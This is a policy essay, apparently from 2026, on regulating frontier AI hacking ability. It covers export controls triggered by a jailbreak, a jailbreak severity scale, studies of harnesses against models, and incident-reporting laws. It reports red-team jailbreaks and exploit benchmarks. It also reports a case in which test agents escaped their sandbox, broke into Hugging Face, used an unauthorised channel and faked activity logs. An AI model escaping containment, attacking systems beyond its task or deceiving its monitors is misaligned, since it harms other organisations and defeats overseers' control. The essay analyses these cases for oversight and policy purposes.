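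The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the administration's version, as given by the Trump adviser David Sacks. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort against something close to a cyberweapon. Another possible reason is that officials feared a group linked to China had got into Mythos and might copy it, according to a single-source report mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking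 Mythos?*

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It repeated the tasks with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single exploit demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn, including one from a company outside American control.

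Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon's researchers could check the claim. The government's better argument is that a jailbreak shown to unlock a minor task might unlock a serious one with more work, and officials couldn't know on June 12 that it wouldn't. That would justify a short suspension to find out. It doesn't explain why the order depended on users' nationality, or why it included Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards because Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners.

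The US lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter cited appropriate safeguards and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on release standards, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. A June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

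Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but wrongly flags routine coding more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

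The 99% figure is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic replies that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that its monitoring should flag an account that triggers the classifier dozens of times.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he described as the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said letters of this kind don't need their approval and this one had no interagency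 review. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread. His answer supports Conner's view that developers can't treat the government's requests as optional.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law developed around things that cross borders. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. BIS had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Mayer Brown counts three published opinions that say so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote use. The vote suggests that many legislators thought existing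 law did not adequately cover it.

To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that an answer from Fable is such a release, because the user never sees the model's parameters or code. Commerce would likely reply that a rival who collects enough answers can use them to train a copy, a process called distillation. The essay counters that the rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

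That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models this way. But distillation takes huge numbers of requests. The danger could justify a limit on bulk use, though it is a poor reason to stop an engineer in Toronto from asking a single question.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a working exploit might count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A control on answers containing such exploits would at least target the danger, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

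Even if the order was lawful, nationality was a bad basis for it. The letter allowed an American criminal in Ohio to use Fable 5 but not a Canadian who defends a hospital network. It also applied to foreign engineers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) overstates the order's effect in claiming that it locked most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models. The claim relies on the share of staff born abroad, but the order exempted citizens and permanent residents regardless of birthplace.

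Export law does have the advantage of speed. Commerce got two models off the market within hours, and no other American statute offers an obvious way to do that. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could act just as fast with less secrecy by publishing a temporary control that names the technical features it considers dangerous. But the control would still regulate exports, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that a system built to control things can govern capabilities that people use remotely.

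### Grading a jailbreak from 0 to 4

The dispute escalated partly because Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Once Fable 5 was available again, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

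Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, or in other words its uplift.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

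They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if no fix is in sight or the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a notorious logging software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that did the same today would rate 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

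By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would rate 0 or close to it if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right. A regulator could use the scale to avoid recalling a model for doing something a free scanner can also do.

But rating a jailbreak against what is already available lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Once one company releases a model that will write a certain kind of exploit for anybody, a jailbreak that gets the same exploit from Fable 5 adds nothing, and its rating falls. The lower rating accurately reflects what Fable 5's safeguards still achieve, but it doesn't measure the total danger, which has gone up. The draft also doesn't specify who does the scoring. If developers rate jailbreaks of their own models, they will be tempted to find that weaker models could have done the same, so an outside body would have to repeat the comparison.

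### What allied countries learned

The June order made no exception for allies at first. Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries, but the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 were American, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for the foreign ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that countries with no frontier developer can lose a model overnight through no fault of its supplier, usually with no claim under their contracts. France's president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off.

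Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Few countries could do the same with AI, because the cost of training the best models at least doubles each year and the United States and China control about 90% of the necessary computing power. The two researchers therefore recommend a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects and open-weight models that a country runs on its own machines. However, open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and China could withhold its future releases.

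Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the shutdown and advertised it as free of borders. They say the timing was no coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response to the shutdown, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so its release is poor evidence that the order changed anyone's plans.

Woodward and Rogoyski themselves call the security risk prospective, since most break-ins still exploit basic failings that can be fixed without a frontier model. The dependence didn't end with the June order. When deciding who gets access to its more powerful tiers, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could compel the applicant to share that access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and some contractors that protect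 allied governments fit that description. An ally that wants to use Mythos to test its power grid needs a review in which the US government takes part.

### Time to patch

The best argument for restriction is that, although others will catch up, defenders who get the ability first can fix flaws before attackers find them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Uren reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser after getting access to Mythos Preview. Users who have installed those fixes are safe from those flaws, whoever later has the model.

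Uren still doubts that a 90-day head start would achieve much. He cites Niels Provos, a former senior engineer at Google, who used older models and a good harness to rediscover flaws that Mythos had found. Provos is an expert and had the advantage of knowing there were flaws to find, so his result doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. It does suggest that restricting the newest model holds back unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, such as the foreign intelligence services that export controls are aimed at.

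Slow repairs also use up the head start. Anthropic says its model now finds flaws faster than people can check, report and fix them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source projects with that work. Letterbox is far too small for Glasswing, and its two volunteers couldn't apply for Defense Access to a Mythos model until October, six months after the first partners got access. To justify keeping a model from the public, a government should be able to say which systems defenders are repairing in the meantime, and should set a date on which the restriction ends unless someone shows that more time is needed.

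## Whether the ability lies in the model or in the software around it

Pre-release tests run a model inside a harness, the software around it, so the score measures the hacking ability of the two together. Rules on models are based on the assumption that this ability comes from the model. If most of it comes from the harness, a government that restricts the model leaves most of the ability available. Regulators can focus much less on harnesses if the model provides most of it.

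### Nine planted flaws and a very small model

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines in five files and planted nine flaws of different types, such as memory errors and a password written into the code. They also used some notoriously risky functions correctly, so that a tool that merely searches for suspicious words would raise false alarms. Their model has 1.2 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a laptop.

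In the full version, seven copies of the model with different roles read the code over three rounds. Fixed search patterns picked out suspicious lines for them, and another component tidied up the categories they gave to flaws. The harness also fuzzed the program, feeding it odd inputs to see whether it failed. The researchers wrote the first inputs by hand, the model varied them, and AddressSanitizer, a standard tool for detecting memory errors, recorded the crashes. This version found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

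When the researchers then removed the search patterns, the handwritten inputs and the category fixes, the model triggered none of the nine flaws. It identified the right line for two of them and the right type for only one. Some of the inputs it proposed contained placeholder text or commands that broke off halfway.

The perfect score means little by itself, because Riegler and colleagues had revised the harness through five versions against these same nine flaws. An early version reached 100% by reading the answers from comments in the source code. They rely on the difference between finding nine flaws and finding none with the same model and the same program. They acknowledge that one small program can't show what would happen on real software. They also don't claim that harnesses matter more than models, because they never varied the model's size.

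Search patterns and handwritten inputs, checked by AddressSanitizer, account for seven of the nine finds. The only find credited to the model's reading of the code duplicated one that another component had already made. The harness would probably have found nearly all the flaws without a model, which makes the experiment much weaker evidence that a good harness can make a tiny model dangerous. A regulator who attributed all nine finds to the model would be crediting it with the work of ordinary security tools.

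### The same model in a better harness

AgentFlow, a system that designs harnesses automatically, provides better evidence of that kind, though it uses much larger models. In *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) describe a harness as a network of agents with set roles, instructions, tools and lines of communication. AgentFlow runs the harness and collects signals from the target program, such as which code ran and where it crashed. It then uses those signals to rewrite whichever part of the harness caused a failure.

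According to Riegler and colleagues, publicly ranked harnesses running the same model scored from 20% to 80% on a set of 89 command-line tasks. AgentFlow reached 84.3% on that set with Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks cover general computer work rather than hacking. A public ranking also includes some poor harnesses, so a competent builder would gain less than the fourfold range suggests.

In the other test, AgentFlow used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to find ten zero-days in Google's Chrome browser, all of which Google confirmed. Two were critical flaws that allow an escape from the browser's sandbox. The search took 192 chips seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is about $65,000, which an organised gang could afford. Restricting the best American models would not have prevented such a search. The Chrome result doesn't show how many of the ten flaws the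 same model would have found with a simpler harness.

The best evidence that the ability lies in the model comes from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tested nine models on 41 Chrome flaws using the same plain harness. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the flaws far enough to run its own code, while none of the eight publicly available models got that far on any. Putting GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness raised its total from zero to one and cut the cost per attempt to about a fifth.

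Six months later, a study using the same benchmark found that the harness made a larger difference. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 of the flaws, all of which Mythos Preview had fully exploited. MiMo earned 32.4% of the available credit in the benchmark's original harness and 67.0% in an improved one. This comparison is fair because MiMo could take up to 2,000 turns in both. MiMo's higher score also exceeds the 58.6% that the paper calculated for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns, which favors MiMo. A developer who tested MiMo only in the original harness would have measured less than half the score it earned in the improved one.

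### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

In April 2026 the security firm AISLE tested whether small, cheap models could spot flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, one model produced a full explanation and another labelled the code robust.

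But AISLE had cut out the faulty FreeBSD function and told the models that the length of the data the function copies comes from the network. In Letterbox, the equivalent would be showing someone the ten lines that fetch a file and mentioning that the file name comes from the patient's browser. Someone searching the whole program has to notice those lines among thousands of others, then trace the file name through other files to learn that nothing has checked it. Knowing the location alone makes a large difference. In tests of *Ulysses* (2026), a harness for writing web exploits, the agent exploited 10 of 25 applications when it was told where the flaw was, and 4 when it wasn't.

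A searcher also has to dismiss the code that has no flaw. After a critic's challenge, AISLE showed six models a repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Repaired code is a hard case because it closely resembles the flawed version. But even if the error rate on ordinary code were only 5%, a model checking a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, would raise about 50 false alarms along with the real one. Somebody would have to check them all, or a harness would have to test them.

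A rival firm, Semgrep, tried to repeat the result while giving the models less help. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, no model found the flaw when given the entire file, and none found it reliably even when given only the right function. The models succeeded once the prompt described how the flaw worked, and Semgrep says AISLE's prompts had done the same.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the question. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs flaws with whatever model suits the task, and its founder, Stanislav Fort, concludes that the lasting advantage lies in the system, not the model. But he acknowledges that the test doesn't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves, and that none of them came up with the method Mythos Preview used to fit its attack into the available space.

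AISLE has since answered part of the objection. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple harness with small models scanned whole codebases, detected the FreeBSD flaw, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE published the harness, so others can check. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports similar results from outside AISLE, where a researcher used an open-source harness to find new zero-days with commercial models and with the open-weight GLM 5.1.

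People still cite the first test as evidence for more than it showed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the eight-out-of-eight result to argue against tiered access to frontier models, because attackers already have open models that match Mythos at identifying certain flaws. That claim is true for recognising the FreeBSD flaw in an isolated function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AISLE's test to asking the models to describe a lockpick without asking them to make one and try it on a door.

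### Whether stronger models need less harness

A better model might make the harness unimportant. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for penetration testing, says researchers have replaced elaborate early harnesses with simpler ones as models improved, although small models still need the support. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found the same trend in software repair. Moving from a minimal harness to a full-featured one raised one Qwen model's score by about 6 percentage points, but raised a later, stronger Qwen model's score by only 2.67.

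Studies of coding agents also find that the model matters more than the harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the differences in ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the particular pairing, among runs with enough overlap to compare. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. All these percentages depend on what the researchers chose to compare. Three competent harnesses will differ little, and adding a bad one would raise the harness's share.

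In other experiments, stronger models gained more from the harness on some tasks. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes an experiment by Starace, who had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the harness. On the harder tasks, however, the most capable model gained the most. The paper also describes a comparison of ten models by Hu and colleagues, in which stronger models gained less from the harness on repair tasks but more on open-ended work.

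The most relevant study, *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models could recognize security flaws. An AI agent repeatedly rewrote the harness, the software around the model, after seeing the mistakes made with the previous version. A model scored a point only if it flagged a vulnerable function and also cleared the repaired version. A harness developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised that model's score on unseen code by 8.4 percentage points and the newer Opus 5's by 14.7. The models saw one function at a time, so the study doesn't measure how well they search a codebase for flaws.

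The findings are compatible if models stop needing a harness for one kind of task and people then give them harder tasks, where a harness helps again. Harnesses will probably keep helping for some time with searching a large codebase or building a browser exploit, because these tasks are longer and more open-ended than repairing a reported bug.

A regulator cannot solve the problem by testing every model in one official harness either. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of defensive security work, a harness built for one model lowered another's success rate by 12.2 points, and each model gained most from the harness built for it. When Lee and Brumley added coaching messages during their tests, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8.

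### A duty for whoever builds the harness

Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do should have the duty to assess its hacking ability. In their experiment, that is the person who built the harness. The model's developer can't assess this ability alone, because its tests show only what its own prompts and harness brought out. They want developers to publish such results as a lower bound on the model's ability, along with the test conditions, and to test open-weight models especially hard before release.

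European law already bases some duties on control over a system or product. Riegler and colleagues read the AI Act as making a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system or substantially modifies it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they build into a product, including free ones. But the AI Act's roles don't fit harness builders well, such as a consultant who downloads an open-weight model and builds a harness to look for flaws in programs like Letterbox.

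| Role in the AI Act | Why it may not cover the consultant |
| --- | --- |
| Provider | The consultant didn't develop the model, and may never put the harness on the market or into service |
| Deployer | In-house testing may not involve any use that the Act regulates |
| Importer | The consultant doesn't bring anyone else's system into the EU market |
| Distributor | The consultant doesn't supply anyone else's system to customers |

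The rules on modification don't clearly cover someone who builds a harness either. The one for high-risk systems applies only if such a system was already on the market, and lawyers could dispute whether an open-weight general-purpose model counts. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training computation, and a harness takes none. Riegler and colleagues accept that regulators might stretch one of these rules to cover the builder, but they don't think the rules were designed for that. The gap is probably narrower for a firm that sells its harness, since it puts a product on the market.

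Attackers will not comply with the duty, as Riegler and colleagues acknowledge. They would impose it only on people who report or rely on figures about ability, such as evaluators, red teams and the testers who advise buyers. They still want restrictions on models for everyone else. The duty would not directly stop any attacks, but it could keep a government from restricting the wrong model, or clearing a dangerous one, because of a score that depended on the harness.

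Defenders of model restrictions can also reply that good harnesses take skill, so an ordinary criminal without a frontier model would be left with something like the version that triggered none of the nine flaws. Riegler and colleagues concede that their harness took months of work, but answer that states and organised criminals have the skill, and that others can copy a harness once someone publishes it. Britain's NCSC has already seen attackers use ready-made red-teaming frameworks. Automation weakens the skill argument further. AgentFlow and MetaVul both improve harnesses automatically, and MetaVul needed at most 15 rounds of revision, although experts still had to set up both systems.

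A broad duty would also fall on volunteers who publish a free harness and can't afford to test it with every new model. A regulator could limit the duty to cases where someone uses a score to restrict, buy or certify a model. Whoever reports the score would then give the model's results in a plain harness and in the best one available. A third run, with the harness but no model, would show how much of the result came from ordinary tools.

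## Making AI developers report capabilities and incidents

An AI developer is usually the first to learn what its model can do, and often the first to learn that something has gone wrong. A reporting duty requires the developer to share some of that information with a government or the public. Such a duty concerns the model, unlike a duty to report a software flaw. If a model finds the flaw in Letterbox, a flaw report goes to the two volunteers who can repair it. In a capability report, the developer tells a regulator that the model can find flaws of that kind. In an incident report, the developer tells the regulator that the model has broken into a clinic.

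### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a short report on a new model by the time of its release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their tests for catastrophic risk, say how far outsiders took part, and publish and follow a safety framework. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

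The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Most "critical safety incidents" involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which refers to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if it hurts nobody, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

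SB 53 does not cover most criminal misuse, because it counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a model through break-ins at every clinic that runs Letterbox, the developer would not have to report the attack, even if the damage passed $1 billion.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions. The governor signed its final form on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Large developers pay for the office and must file their ownership and contact details with it.

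The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The code of practice adds reporting deadlines that depend on the harm, and it names cyberattacks. Its signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release it.

None of these laws makes a developer report a dangerous ability as soon as it shows up in testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on June 25, 2026, comes closer. It covers dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill applies to and would have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents on to leaders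 in Congress.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
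| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, first report | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | 7 days after discovery | Secretary of Commerce |

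The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. By comparison, the European maximum of 3% of revenue would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. In both states, the penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

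### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's live systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and was running them on machines that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal research model carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had been looking for the answers to the test.

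The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team noticed AI agents communicating through a channel they weren't supposed to have and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage on July 5 didn't understand how serious this was, and testing resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them, and the company announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 led its staff to discover the link the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed the link publicly on July 21.

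California officials don't think SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no similar public disclosure rule for a developer whose model does the hacking. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

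SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception of the developer, and only in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the law's wording doesn't support KQED's claim that it expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring, so OpenAI arguably had to report it if it also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

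The European code provides a better argument for a duty to report. OpenAI has signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks in which a model was involved. The AI Act's exemption for internal use probably covers the research model, but it may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. OpenAI could reply that the copies in the test were also for internal use.

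If all these deadlines had applied and run from July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 23 under New York's law, July 25 under the European code, July 27 under the House bill and August 4 under California's law. It disclosed the incident publicly before any of those dates. The important delay was the six weeks or so between the first signs in late May and the break-in. Neither state law would have required a report in May, because the agents had not yet injured anyone or done nearly enough damage to qualify.

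New York's wording would help a little in a case like this, because the 72 hours can start when the developer learns the facts, even if it hasn't decided what they mean. But the law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, one team had seen the activity, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't understand its significance.

### A failure of containment

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic warned that its models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Meta said in August that its AI had hacked another company. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

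Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the people who turned off the safeguards and relied on weak isolation. They describe the incident as a failure to contain the models, that is, to keep them from reaching anything outside the test. Rules on public release would not have prevented it, because OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. Vetting customers wouldn't have helped either, because no customer was involved.

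Woodward and Rogoyski go too far when they write that the models did what OpenAI instructed them to do. OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to attack another company, and it describes their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because good isolation would have protected Hugging Face whether or not the models were following instructions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, took a similar view at a House hearing on December 2. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, quotes him as saying that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs.

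Reporting laws address the problem more directly than release rules do. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined, even if it never releases the model. However, because developers write their own frameworks, they can make their commitments so vague that they are hard to violate.

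### What regulators learn, and what they can do with it

No one has yet published a count of the incidents that developers have reported under the state laws, so there is no evidence of what officials did with the reports. California's first annual summary is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028, and both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

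The most informative figure so far comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, and many of the incidents may have been minor, but it is far higher than the number of cases the public has heard about in any detail.

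The state had subpoenaed OpenAI for this information. It says the company replied with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI answers that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. Fifteen states have also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Senator Josh Hawley sent it 16 questions, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A clear duty to hand over a list of such incidents could have prevented much of this dispute.

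Some Republicans would rather use existing law than write new reporting rules. California's case relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 per violation. But Johnson points out that the main federal law against hacking requires intent, and in many of these cases nobody had asked the agent to break in. Lawsuits also start after the damage, and only if someone finds out about it.

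Reporting also depends on developers' candour. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Mission Local found that they could examine only 18 days of activity, starting on June 26, even though OpenAI had seen irregularities in May. The groups also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by protecting employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger. Audits would also help. In September California enacted two laws that set up a system of outside verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, though the registry isn't due until 2029.

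These duties put little burden on defenders. They don't block requests or delay access to a model, and Letterbox's volunteers would have nothing to file. The main security risk is that attackers might learn of a weakness from a report before anyone has fixed it. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from public-records requests and lets developers redact what they publish, as long as they keep the full version for five years. OpenAI disclosed details in stages after the Hugging Face intrusion. It first said only that its models had exploited a flaw in another company's software and that it had told the maker. It named the product a week later. But secrecy also keeps other developers from learning from incidents, and a yearly summary may reach them too late to help.

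A report can help stop an attack only if someone acts on it. California's emergency office can review a report and share it with other officials, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a test. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a model down. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty would apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". A developer whose model broke into another company during a test might therefore not have to tell the Secretary.

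A more useful rule would require developers to report any unauthorised access by a model to the internet or to someone else's systems, even if it does no harm or happens in a test. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report what its team saw in late May. The state would have received the report about a month before the break-in under California's 15-day deadline, or about six weeks before under New York's 72-hour deadline. The rule would produce many minor reports, but if the figure in California's lawsuit is any guide, a small office could read them all.

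## Rules for reporting and fixing the flaws that AI finds

Anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's software has to decide whom to tell and when. In most countries, custom governs this decision more than law does. That custom, called coordinated disclosure, is under strain because of the number of flaws that AI models find.

### From private report to publication

Suppose Anthropic's researchers use a model to find the missing check in Letterbox. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out what they would do next:

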